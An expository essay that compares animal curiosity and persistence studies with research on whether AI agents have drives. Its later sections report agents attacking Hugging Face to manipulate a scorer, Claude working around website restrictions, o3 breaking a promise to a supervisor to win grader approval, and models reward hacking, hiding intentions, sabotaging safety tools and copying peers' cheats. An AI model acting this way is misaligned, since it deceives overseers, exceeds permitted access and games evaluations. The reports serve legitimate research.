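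Successful birds spent an average of 246 seconds on the nest-box before they got in, whereas unsuccessful birds spent 269 seconds on it during the whole test. The successful birds were more accurate, meaning that a larger share of their contacts were with the door or string rather than other parts of the nest-box. After the door first moved, accuracy rose from 36% to 51% among birds that went on to succeed, but stayed at about 32% among the others. Some birds got in several times, and by the fifth entry their accuracy was 90%. Cauchard and colleagues concluded that the successful birds had learned to associate the string with the door's movement, and that this learning mattered more than any other factor they measured.

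The great tits provide much better evidence of learning than the pheasants, but motivation could still have contributed. Females solved the problem in 53% of their tests and males in 33%. The researchers think this may be because mothers were more eager to reach the chicks. An eager parent might also watch more closely when the door moves and so learn faster. The comparison of times is less informative than it looks, because timing stopped when a bird got in, and a bird that succeeded after one minute might have kept trying for an hour if it had needed to.

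### Wolves, dogs and possums

Wolves often do better than dogs at puzzles, and this may simply be because they try for longer. *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving* (Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which wolf pups started on each puzzle box immediately and kept going until they solved it or ran out of time. Dog pups soon looked to people for attention and then lay down.

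To find out how early this difference appears, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues compared 17 wolf pups and 18 dog pups raised in the same conditions. At five weeks, the wolves spent more time exploring an unfamiliar room. At six and eight weeks, they spent more time investigating a moving toy dog and a remote-controlled car. The dogs showed no more signs of fear than the wolves, and staying close to people did not explain why they explored less. The results show that the wolves were more interested in new things, but the pups had nothing to solve, so the results don't show whether this interest makes wolves better at puzzles.

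Another possible explanation is self-control, because an animal often has to stop reaching straight for food before it can find a way round an obstacle. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and Range (2018), in *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities*, compared adult dogs and wolves on four tests of self-control and found no difference. In earlier tests, dogs had done better at reaching into the open end of a clear cylinder, and wolves had done better at walking around a fence. Brucks and colleagues add that a wolf struggling against someone who is keeping it from food may lack self-control or may just be frustrated.

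Harris, Wat and colleagues (2023), in *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused*, left puzzles baited with sultanas overnight on a university campus in Sydney and filmed the 25 wild possums that visited them. On their first attempts, more persistent possums, meaning those that spent a larger share of their visit working on a puzzle, were more likely to solve it. This share is a better measure of persistence than total time, which tends to increase the longer an animal fails. Like the pheasants, the possums were not significantly faster the second time they solved a puzzle. But adults solved the hardest puzzle faster than young possums did, even after the researchers allowed for persistence. The adults may have had useful experience, but the comparison included only three young possums.

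### Why persistence is hard to separate from skill

An animal has to touch a box to open it, so contact and success will be correlated to some extent. Prasher, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing innovators*, had this problem when testing 70 black-capped chickadees, which had to pull out a lever in one task and tear through paper in another. Their statistical method compared each bird at the time it solved a task with the other birds at that same time. The successful bird had to be touching the task then, while most of the others probably were not. Persistence would therefore seem to predict success even if it had no influence, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the effect they found.

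A simple model shows how skill and willingness become mixed up. Suppose that each contact has a probability p of opening the box, and that an animal will make up to n contacts before it gives up. Its chance of success is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p represents skill and n represents willingness. Four imaginary birds might perform as follows.

| Bird | Skill p | Willingness n | Chance of success | Average contacts made |
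|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and keen | 5% | 30 | 79% | 16 |
| Skilled and half-hearted | 20% | 5 | 67% | 3 |
| Skilled and keen | 20% | 30 | 99.9% | 5 |
| Skilled and uninterested | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The unskilled, keen bird succeeds more often than the skilled, half-hearted one, so success is a poor measure of skill. The number of contacts is also a poor measure of willingness. The two keen birds are equally willing, but the skilled one makes about a third as many contacts because it usually gets the food early and stops, so an observer might think it was less persistent. The same effect could explain why successful great tits spent less time on the nest-box.

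In real animals, p can rise as they learn where to touch. A keen animal has more chances to learn, so its willingness can increase its skill. Measuring the accuracy of each contact, as Cauchard and colleagues did, helps show when this happens, but not why one animal learned and another didn't.

It is better to measure willingness separately from the puzzle. The pheasants' speed in taking the free worm was a separate measure, because taking it was not part of solving the task. Fear could also have slowed a bird, though van Horik and Madden think it is unlikely to explain much. The birds became quicker after their first test, perhaps because they had got used to the chamber, but successful birds still reached the worm sooner than unsuccessful ones. Changing an animal's motivation, as Birch did, is better still, because the same animal can then be compared with itself at different levels of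 motivation.

Researchers can also check whether the same animals do well at different tasks. Among the chickadees, a bird's success, speed and number of contacts in the lever task did not predict how it would do in the paper task. This counts equally against the idea that both tasks measured a general problem-solving ability and the idea that a general eagerness decided both results. However, the birds could see the food in only one task, and the researchers withheld food beforehand only in the other.

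### Animals that do not take part

Motivation affects whether animals show what they can do. The skilled, uninterested bird in the table would get the same score as a bird that could never open the box. Some researchers would record both as failures, and others would leave them out for not taking part. Either way, a test like this cannot identify an able animal with no drive, because the animal would not attempt it.

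An examiner could find out that KD was intelligent by asking him questions, but researchers can't tell an animal to try its best. They discovered what unrewarded rats and dopamine-deficient mice had learned only by later giving them a reason to use it. Rössler and colleagues tried to interest their unmotivated cockatoos with food, but some still rarely touched the boxes. These birds might have been as capable as the others, or much less so.

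This limits what we can infer from studies that link persistence to success. Even if keen animals were no more skilled on average than uninterested ones, the keen animals would still open more boxes. The link is therefore good evidence that animals need some drive to use their abilities in these tests, but not that animals with less drive have less ability.

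## Whether AI systems need drives to learn or to choose goals

AI systems make it easier to study separately whether a mind needs drives to acquire an ability and whether it needs them to use it. Researchers can train one system with a curiosity reward and another without, or give identical copies of a trained model different instructions. They also do not have to motivate a language model, as they might motivate an animal by withholding food, because it attempts a problem as soon as it receives one.

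### Learning from other people's curiosity

Somebody once had to find out that mixing bleach with ammonia gives off a poisonous gas. A language model learns this from the warnings people have written since. During training, the penalty for each word or fragment it predicts is

L = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually came next. If it gives the word "toxic" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7. A network that has learned what the mixture does will tend to predict such sentences better. By reducing this penalty over an enormous amount of text, training gives the network much of what people discovered by experimenting, travelling and asking questions. It also learns from their failures, because people write about those too.

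The network does not select its training text. A sentence it predicts poorly changes its weights but does not cause it to search for more text on the same subject. The network therefore benefits from the writers' curiosity without being curious.

Animals cannot use what others have learned through exploration as easily as AI systems can. A kitten has to practise pouncing because no adult cat can copy its skill into the kitten's brain. Engineers can copy the weights of a trained robot into a new one, which then has to adjust only to differences between the two bodies.

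Text covers only what people have tried and thought worth recording, so a model cannot learn everything about a new machine or disease from it. But knowledge of familiar things helps with unfamiliar ones. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that people and language models playing new computer games both worked out some of the rules before seeing them in action, by comparing the games with things they already knew. What a model learns from people's past exploration can thus reduce how much it has to explore for itself, even in an unfamiliar setting.

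### Agents that start from nothing

An agent that learns only from its own actions is in a much harder position. Suppose its only reward is for opening a door, which takes ten correct button presses in a row, with four buttons to choose from each time. Random pressing will open the door about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring one over another.

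A curiosity reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The simplest kind pays it for being surprised:

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a summary of the situation that follows action a, and φ̂(s, a) is the agent's prediction of that summary. The agent gets the most reward for actions whose results it cannot yet predict. As its predictions improve, the reward for those actions shrinks and other actions become more attractive.

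However, some things never become predictable. For example, a robot might choose between switching on a lamp and watching television static. The lamp's true brightness is 1, but the robot first predicts 0 and then moves its prediction halfway towards 1 after each try. The static is 0 or 1 at random, so the robot's best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. An alternative is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in error since the previous try.

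| Try | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress | Static: error | Static: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

From the third try onwards, a robot rewarded for prediction error earns more reward from the static than from the lamp, so it might watch the static indefinitely. A robot rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the static and soon very little from the lamp, so it has an incentive to look for something else.

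Other intrinsic rewards pay an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited (entropy rewards) or for having control over what happens (competence rewards). Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains a competence measure called empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The quantity I measures, in bits, how much the choice of action A tells us about the next situation S′, and empowerment is the highest value of I over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of a grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three possible outcomes and empowerment is about 1.58 bits. The agent will therefore prefer open space, but Belikov notes that it could then keep moving between the same few places in a small area.

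*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 rewards based on curiosity, entropy or competence. Agents explored without a task while a neural network learned to predict the results of their actions. A separate controller then learned tasks by simulating them in that network, before the agent had practised any of them. The tests included 25 tasks with simulated bodies and Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and make tools.

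Curiosity rewards did best overall. On the body tasks, many methods did as well as agents that had trained on the task itself. In Craftax, the best method reached only 51% of that level, and many of the entropy and competence rewards gave no benefit. Rewarding simple prediction error worked particularly well there, even though it can attract agents to static, which is always unpredictable.

The experiment shows that a curiosity reward can help an agent learn about a world before it knows its task there. The Craftax result shows that curiosity can also be a poor substitute for an assigned goal. In each case, curiosity affected the predictive network only through the experiences it led the agent to collect. If a person had supplied equally useful experiences, the network should have learned just as much. The part of the agent that explored was separate from the part that performed the tasks,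 so the agent could use what it had learned by exploring without remaining curious.

### Curiosity as a means to an end

Nate Soares has argued that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. He compares curiosity with the fear of death. A competent robot sent to fetch coffee will stay out of a truck's way even if it feels no fear. It can work out that it would fail to fetch the coffee if the truck crushed it, and choose another plan. Similarly, a system that needs to understand the world has to notice surprises and look for explanations. Curiosity makes people do this, but a machine could do it because the explanations would help with another goal.

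Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors, one of which is blocked, and has no idea which. A wrong choice costs ten minutes, and checking a camera costs one. The value of checking is

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 minutes

The robot should therefore look. But if it knows that both corridors are clear, looking wastes a minute, so a robot whose only goal is to get coffee will not look. A curious animal might look anyway, like the monkeys that gave up rewards for information they could not use.

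One objection is that a mind must be quite capable before it can reason in this way. A baby shaking a rattle cannot calculate how useful the knowledge will be in ten years. Curiosity makes young animals practise before they know what the practice is for, and a curiosity reward did something similar for Keller's agents. The objection is weaker for language models, because they can learn from text that it helps to check which corridor is blocked.

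Other critics go further than Soares and doubt that learning requires curiosity even at the start. They think curiosity develops only where exploring is useful, which requires a world with things worth discovering, a memory to store them and enough time to use them. A large group of robots might explore thoroughly without any curious members if each stuck with a different theory until it succeeded or failed, and all of them learned from the results.

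Soares argues that a capable machine could lack curiosity, but he accepts that one might also develop something like it. Both kinds of machine would behave the same way when information is useful. Researchers could distinguish them by offering information that cannot help with the machine's task and seeing whether it will give up anything to get it.

### Problems that somebody else has chosen

A trained model can do a great deal with an assigned goal. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly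 with a single prompt each.

The OpenAI model made progress on about 9% of the problems. New mathematics requires much more persistence than the IQ test on which KD, the stroke patient, scored normally. A mathematician has to choose an approach, notice that it is failing and try another. One request was often enough to start the model on work that would have taken a person sustained effort.

OpenAI's results do not show that the model could have decided which problems were worth solving. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) quotes Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's view that formulating a problem often matters more than solving it. The paper also says that the most creative output from language models depended on careful prompting. The October manuscripts weaken that second claim because most of the problems took only one prompt. However, people had already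 done much of the work of formulating the problems, sometimes over decades, before the model received them.

### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six language models in their prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, software passed the model's output back to it and started the next one. The models could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied.

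All the models found something to do. In seven runs they carried out projects, in four they experimented on their own behaviour, and in seven they wrote philosophically about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time. In one run, o3 studied how ants find food and designed an algorithm that marks bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and, though unable to run it, found four errors by reading the code. In another run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle, did something else, and then designed a better experiment.

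The prompt assigned each of these agents a very broad goal. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it "must proactively choose what to explore". The software also restarted the models after each response, when they would otherwise have stopped, much as an examiner keeps urging a patient to continue. The agents' activity therefore doesn't show that they had more drive than the patients with auto-activation deficit, who did very little when left alone.

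The consistency of some models is better evidence of something like a drive. If Opus turns to philosophy whenever it has a free choice, it has a lasting tendency towards an activity that nobody requested. Szeider thinks such tendencies probably come from training on human text. A model can tend to write about consciousness without caring whether the writing continues, and no agent tried to keep going after its session or asked for more abilities. But ten cycles may have been too few for such wishes to appear, and the agents had very few ways to act on them.

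Other agents that appear to set their own goals also rely on human instructions, because people designed the procedures that make them choose tasks. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent started working, without being given a specific task, when its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It chose its work from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language model that proposes its own next task within a repeating loop.

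A more informative experiment would vary the prompt, giving some agents Szeider's instructions, some a neutral description of their tools, and others permission to end the session at any time. If a model pursued the same sort of project under all three prompts, the instruction to explore could not explain its behavior. If it stopped as soon as it was allowed to, its apparent initiative probably came from the prompt.

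### Choosing which potion to make

Szeider's agents could write about anything, so their choices are hard to compare with a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game with only six goals. Players brewed potions by choosing either two or four ingredients in the right order. They decided which potion to make before each attempt and learned afterwards whether they had succeeded. After 144 free choices, they took a surprise test on every recipe.

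The researchers compared 175 people with five language models, running each model 50 times. The people received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. One of the models, Centaur, had received extra training on data from psychology experiments. The researchers measured how varied the choices were with

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of choices that went to potion i. H is 0 for a player who always makes the same potion and 1.79 for one who makes all six equally often.

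| | Success during free choice | Success in the test | Chose the same potion again | Variety H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it. Its median test score was about 17%, which is what a player who knew one of the six recipes would get. People failed more often during the game because they kept trying potions they had not mastered, and they learned much more as a result.

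This looks like a difference in curiosity, but the models may have understood the game differently from the people. If the goal is to succeed, repeating a known recipe works very well. Many of the people probably got bored of making the same potion, or may have suspected they were being tested. In a version that asked some models to reason step by step, GPT-5's success rate during free choice rose to 99% but its choices became even less varied, so reasoning apparently helped it succeed without making it more curious about the other recipes.

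Gemini learned nearly every recipe in this game, which shows that a language model can explore it widely, although its choices still differed from people's in some ways. The results therefore reflect particular models and their training, rather than all systems without human drives. All five are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

Claude's low score also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the underlying structure, Claude's success during free choice rose from 7% to 45%. Its variety stayed very low, so the new version seems to have helped it find a recipe without making it look for others.

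Asking GPT-5 to learn all six recipes would help separate its abilities from its inclinations. If it learned them easily, it already had the skill but had not adopted the goal. If it still learned only one or two, it probably lacked a good way to explore. Molinaro and colleagues asked models to behave like the human participants, which changed little, but the models still had to infer from that request that they should learn the other recipes.

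### A game with a hidden aim

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that test whether AI can work out what to do in an unfamiliar place. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes games played on a grid of coloured squares by pressing a few keys or clicking squares. The player isn't told the rules or how to win, and has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, and identify the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

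The ARC-AGI-3 report describes players as setting goals based on their "own intrinsic drive" and clues in the game. But the standard prompt for models at launch included the sentence "Your goal is to win," so models were given a general goal and had to discover what would satisfy it. Human testers also had an incentive, since they received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a player can infer a goal more than whether it would set one.

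Scores depend on the number of actions a player uses. The score for a completed level is

S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number a typical successful person needed. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player who matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score about 6.7%.

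In March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Low scores don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a drive to explore, since even a curious person would explore badly if they forgot every theory before the next move. The Decoder reported that a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official setup because the setup discarded its reasoning after each action.

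ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest evidence that memory was a large part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. This improvement did not require giving the model a new motive. In a run with preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

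Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These models can evidently explore well enough to find a hidden goal when a prompt gives them a reason to look.

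People and models may still explore differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, people took another 95.1 actions on average to finish a level after recognising how it worked, while models with supporting software took 49.2. The people may have planned less efficiently, or they may have enjoyed trying things out, but we can't tell which from the number of actions alone. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and aims, unlike most of the real world, where a person may have to decide whether a problem is worth solving.

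### Missing drive or missing skill

Ordinary research requires more of these decisions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

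A person may hand in a first draft because they don't care enough to improve it or because they can't see what is wrong with it. According to O'Reilly, frustration and satisfaction help people decide when to abandon a plan and when to stop, and a model may have nothing that does this. But the models' preference for their own work suggests that poor judgement was at least part of the problem. Training could also have taught them to finish quickly, so they might know how to improve a draft but not be in the habit of doing it.

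Researchers could distinguish these explanations by supplying persistence and judgement separately. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of producing good enough work at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If software makes it try five times, the chance that at least one attempt is good enough is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Those extra attempts help if the model can recognise a good one when it has produced it. A model that can't judge its attempts would do no better than picking one at random.

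| Arrangement | Model that only lacks persistence | Model that also lacks judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Five attempts, and the model chooses | 67% | 20% |
| Five attempts, and an expert chooses | 67% | 67% |

If even the expert found none of the attempts good enough, the model would lack the ability to do the work. If five attempts solved the problem without an expert, researchers could test whether a simple instruction to revise worked as well. Success with that instruction would show that the model could already persist but had not done so unprompted.

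Researchers could use the same method to test whether a model can identify key findings, by giving it a list of results and asking which matter most. A model that chose well when asked, but gave little prominence to the same results in its own reports, would have the skill without using it. If it chose badly even when asked, it would resemble LD, the patient whose planning remained poor after his drive returned. Practice on one test can affect a patient's performance on the next, but researchers could avoid this with a model by starting each test with an identical copy.

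If models turn out to lack drive, engineers might add it as a separate component. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes replacing part of the scaffold around a language model, such as the rules for retrying and stopping, with a component that learns when to continue, stop or change course. The model would still work out how to act.

Shkolnikov has shown that a very simple controller can develop goal-directed behaviour without general reasoning, but has not yet tested the two together. Controllers took turns steering a simulated bacterium, and each lasted longer if it stayed near food. When one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. None was rewarded for finding food or told to look for it. In one version of the experiment, controllers with 20 adjustable numbers came to spend between 68% and 86% of their time near food, up from about 3%.

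These controllers want food in the behaviourist sense, but can do almost nothing else. A language model that solves difficult problems only when asked is nearly the reverse. This contrast makes it more plausible that engineers could build drive and problem-solving ability separately. But they may not get the drive they intended. In another version, the researcher expected the controllers to steer by their sensors, but selection favoured a constant backward push that held the bacterium just inside the feeding area.

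## Whether training AI on harder tasks makes it want things

Developers train language models on harder and longer tasks and reward them for succeeding, seldom intending to give them drives. Soares predicted in 2023 that this training would make models behave more and more as if they wanted things. Several incidents in 2026 seem to support his prediction, but people often conflate three kinds of behaviour when describing these incidents.

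The agent that has to get a company's booking program running by Monday may try one repair after another until bookings work, which is persistence on an assigned goal. It may seek something nobody mentioned, such as access to a second server, because that would help with the bookings. Or it may pursue an aim it picked up in earlier work, such as keeping error logs empty, although this does nothing for the bookings. Only an aim that carries over from one task to another resembles a drive, because a drive makes some outcomes worth pursuing without instruction.

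Researchers can tell these apart by changing the assigned goal and seeing what the agent still pursues. Suppose the company cancels the booking job on Saturday and asks for a newsletter.

| | During the booking job | After the switch to a newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Tries again after each failed repair | Drops the bookings and persists with the newsletter |
| Aim that serves the goal | Seeks a second server | Stops seeking it, unless the newsletter needs it |
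| Aim that carries over | Keeps the error logs empty | Still empties the logs |

Changing an agent's goal once can give a misleading result. Money and computing power help with almost any task, so an agent might keep seeking them under the new goal without caring about them for their own sake. The new goal therefore has to be one that the suspected aim does not serve. It also helps if pursuing the suspected aim interferes with the assigned task. An agent that empties the logs when it has time to spare may only have a habit. If it delivers the newsletter late because it was emptying the logs, and looks for another way in when somebody locks them, it wants them empty in the behaviourist sense.

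### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test on a small scale in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move across a grid to a goal square, and let it see the whole grid. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and others full of walls. The model attempted each grid ten times, and they counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

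On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were correct, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 67% of its moves were correct in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a fixed pattern such as heading for one corner.

In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the key had no effect on its route.

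So the key still attracted the model a little after it had stopped serving the assigned goal. Without the door, 97% of the model's moves were still correct and it almost always reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that they mattered. Neither explanation involves training on hard tasks. Moving the key further from the route would show how long a detour the model would take to reach it.

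When the model went wrong in a maze, it might have misread the grid or not been pursuing the goal. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what the model took each square to be. The probe identified 75% of squares correctly before the model began its written reasoning, and it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

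The researchers then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. This evidence is limited because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the map by chance, and the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the map did.

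The probes also found traces of planning. One predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But in preliminary tests, altering the internal activity changed the model's moves only when every layer of the network was altered at once, so it is unclear how much the model was using what the probes detected.

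These measures concern a goal that the prompt supplied. They support the claim that a model can represent such a goal and plan towards it, which goes beyond wanting in the behaviourist sense. But a plan to reach an assigned square is not itself a drive, just as a translator can plan how to translate a dull manual without any intrinsic desire to translate it.

### Agents that studied their scorer

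In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They hoped to get the scorer to pass them on exercises they could not do. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

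The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers the agents had already worked out would have earned a pass. Much of what the agents did over several days therefore depended on this false belief.

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this. METR also thinks that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". However, the agents that organised the risky experiments often recruited volunteers that had less to lose, because they had little of their budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chance of a pass.

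Anthropic's models have behaved similarly on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Getting past each restriction seems to have been an aim that served the assigned goal, because to finish the job, Claude needed something that the restriction blocked.

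The agents in all these incidents may have been too zealous about their tasks. Anthropic favoured a similar explanation in September, when it assessed earlier and more serious security incidents. Its models kept to their assigned exercises, though they sometimes tried to stop. When researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, although it recognised that the attack was now more likely to do harm. Its persistence evidently did not depend on believing that the exercise was harmless.

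The other reading is that training had given the agents an interest in scores, since a model that works out what graders look for can do well on many tasks. In July the two readings predicted much the same behaviour, because the agents could no longer pass by honest work. The predictions would differ if researchers changed the situation.

| Change | Zeal for the task predicts | Interest in scores predicts |
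|---|---|---|
| Nobody will score the work | The agent keeps trying | The agent makes less effort |
| "This is impossible" earns full marks | The agent keeps trying if it sees any chance | The agent says so and stops |
| The scorer rewards something the user does not want | The agent does what the user wants | The agent does what the scorer rewards |

METR's evidence leans towards the agents pursuing high scores rather than the task itself, because they put so much work into understanding the scorer. But many of them were confident that their exercises were impossible, so even an agent strongly motivated to do the task would have had nothing legitimate left to try. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

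### Changing what the grader rewards

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have made the last of these changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded some feature f of the model's work and another party, such as OpenAI's leaders, wanted the opposite. The documents for the second copy reversed the two. The researchers then measured

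gap = R(grader wants f, leaders do not) − R(leaders want f, grader does not)

where R is how often the model's work has the feature. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the leaders, and zero if it ignores both. Setting the two against each other matters, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too. The researchers put the information into training and not into a prompt, since a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

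They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish a coding job. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
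|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model driven to finish the task should have broken its promise in both conditions. The late version did so mostly when it believed the grader would approve, which fits an interest in scores much better. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so it may have assumed all along that graders reward finishing. The documents changed its behaviour mainly by convincing it that the grader would reward honesty.

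The same tendency appeared on trivial choices. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, over those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and over a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

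This is the best evidence so far that training on tasks can produce an aim that carries over between them. The tasks had little in common except a grader, and when the grader's preferences changed, the model's behaviour changed to match. It is an odd sort of drive, though, because unlike hunger, which leads a rat to look for food even in an empty room, it gives the model nothing particular to do when the model believes that nobody is grading.

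Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users seemed on average to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured graders, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method works on a model whose aims are unknown.

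The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training that would change that aim. Models with either motive would behave alike until the grader lost its power over them.

### Whether cheating carries over

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do so. This wider misbehaviour nearly vanished when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Its spread therefore seems to have depended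 more on whether the model had learned to regard its own conduct as forbidden than on any desire to cheat.

Cheating can also appear without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

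Each agent was a new session of a model whose weights stayed the same. An agent that behaves honestly or dishonestly depending on what is in a file does not seem to have a stable drive to cheat. Vaid also ran something close to the goal-change test by giving agents a second problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the aim mostly disappeared when the conversation ended.

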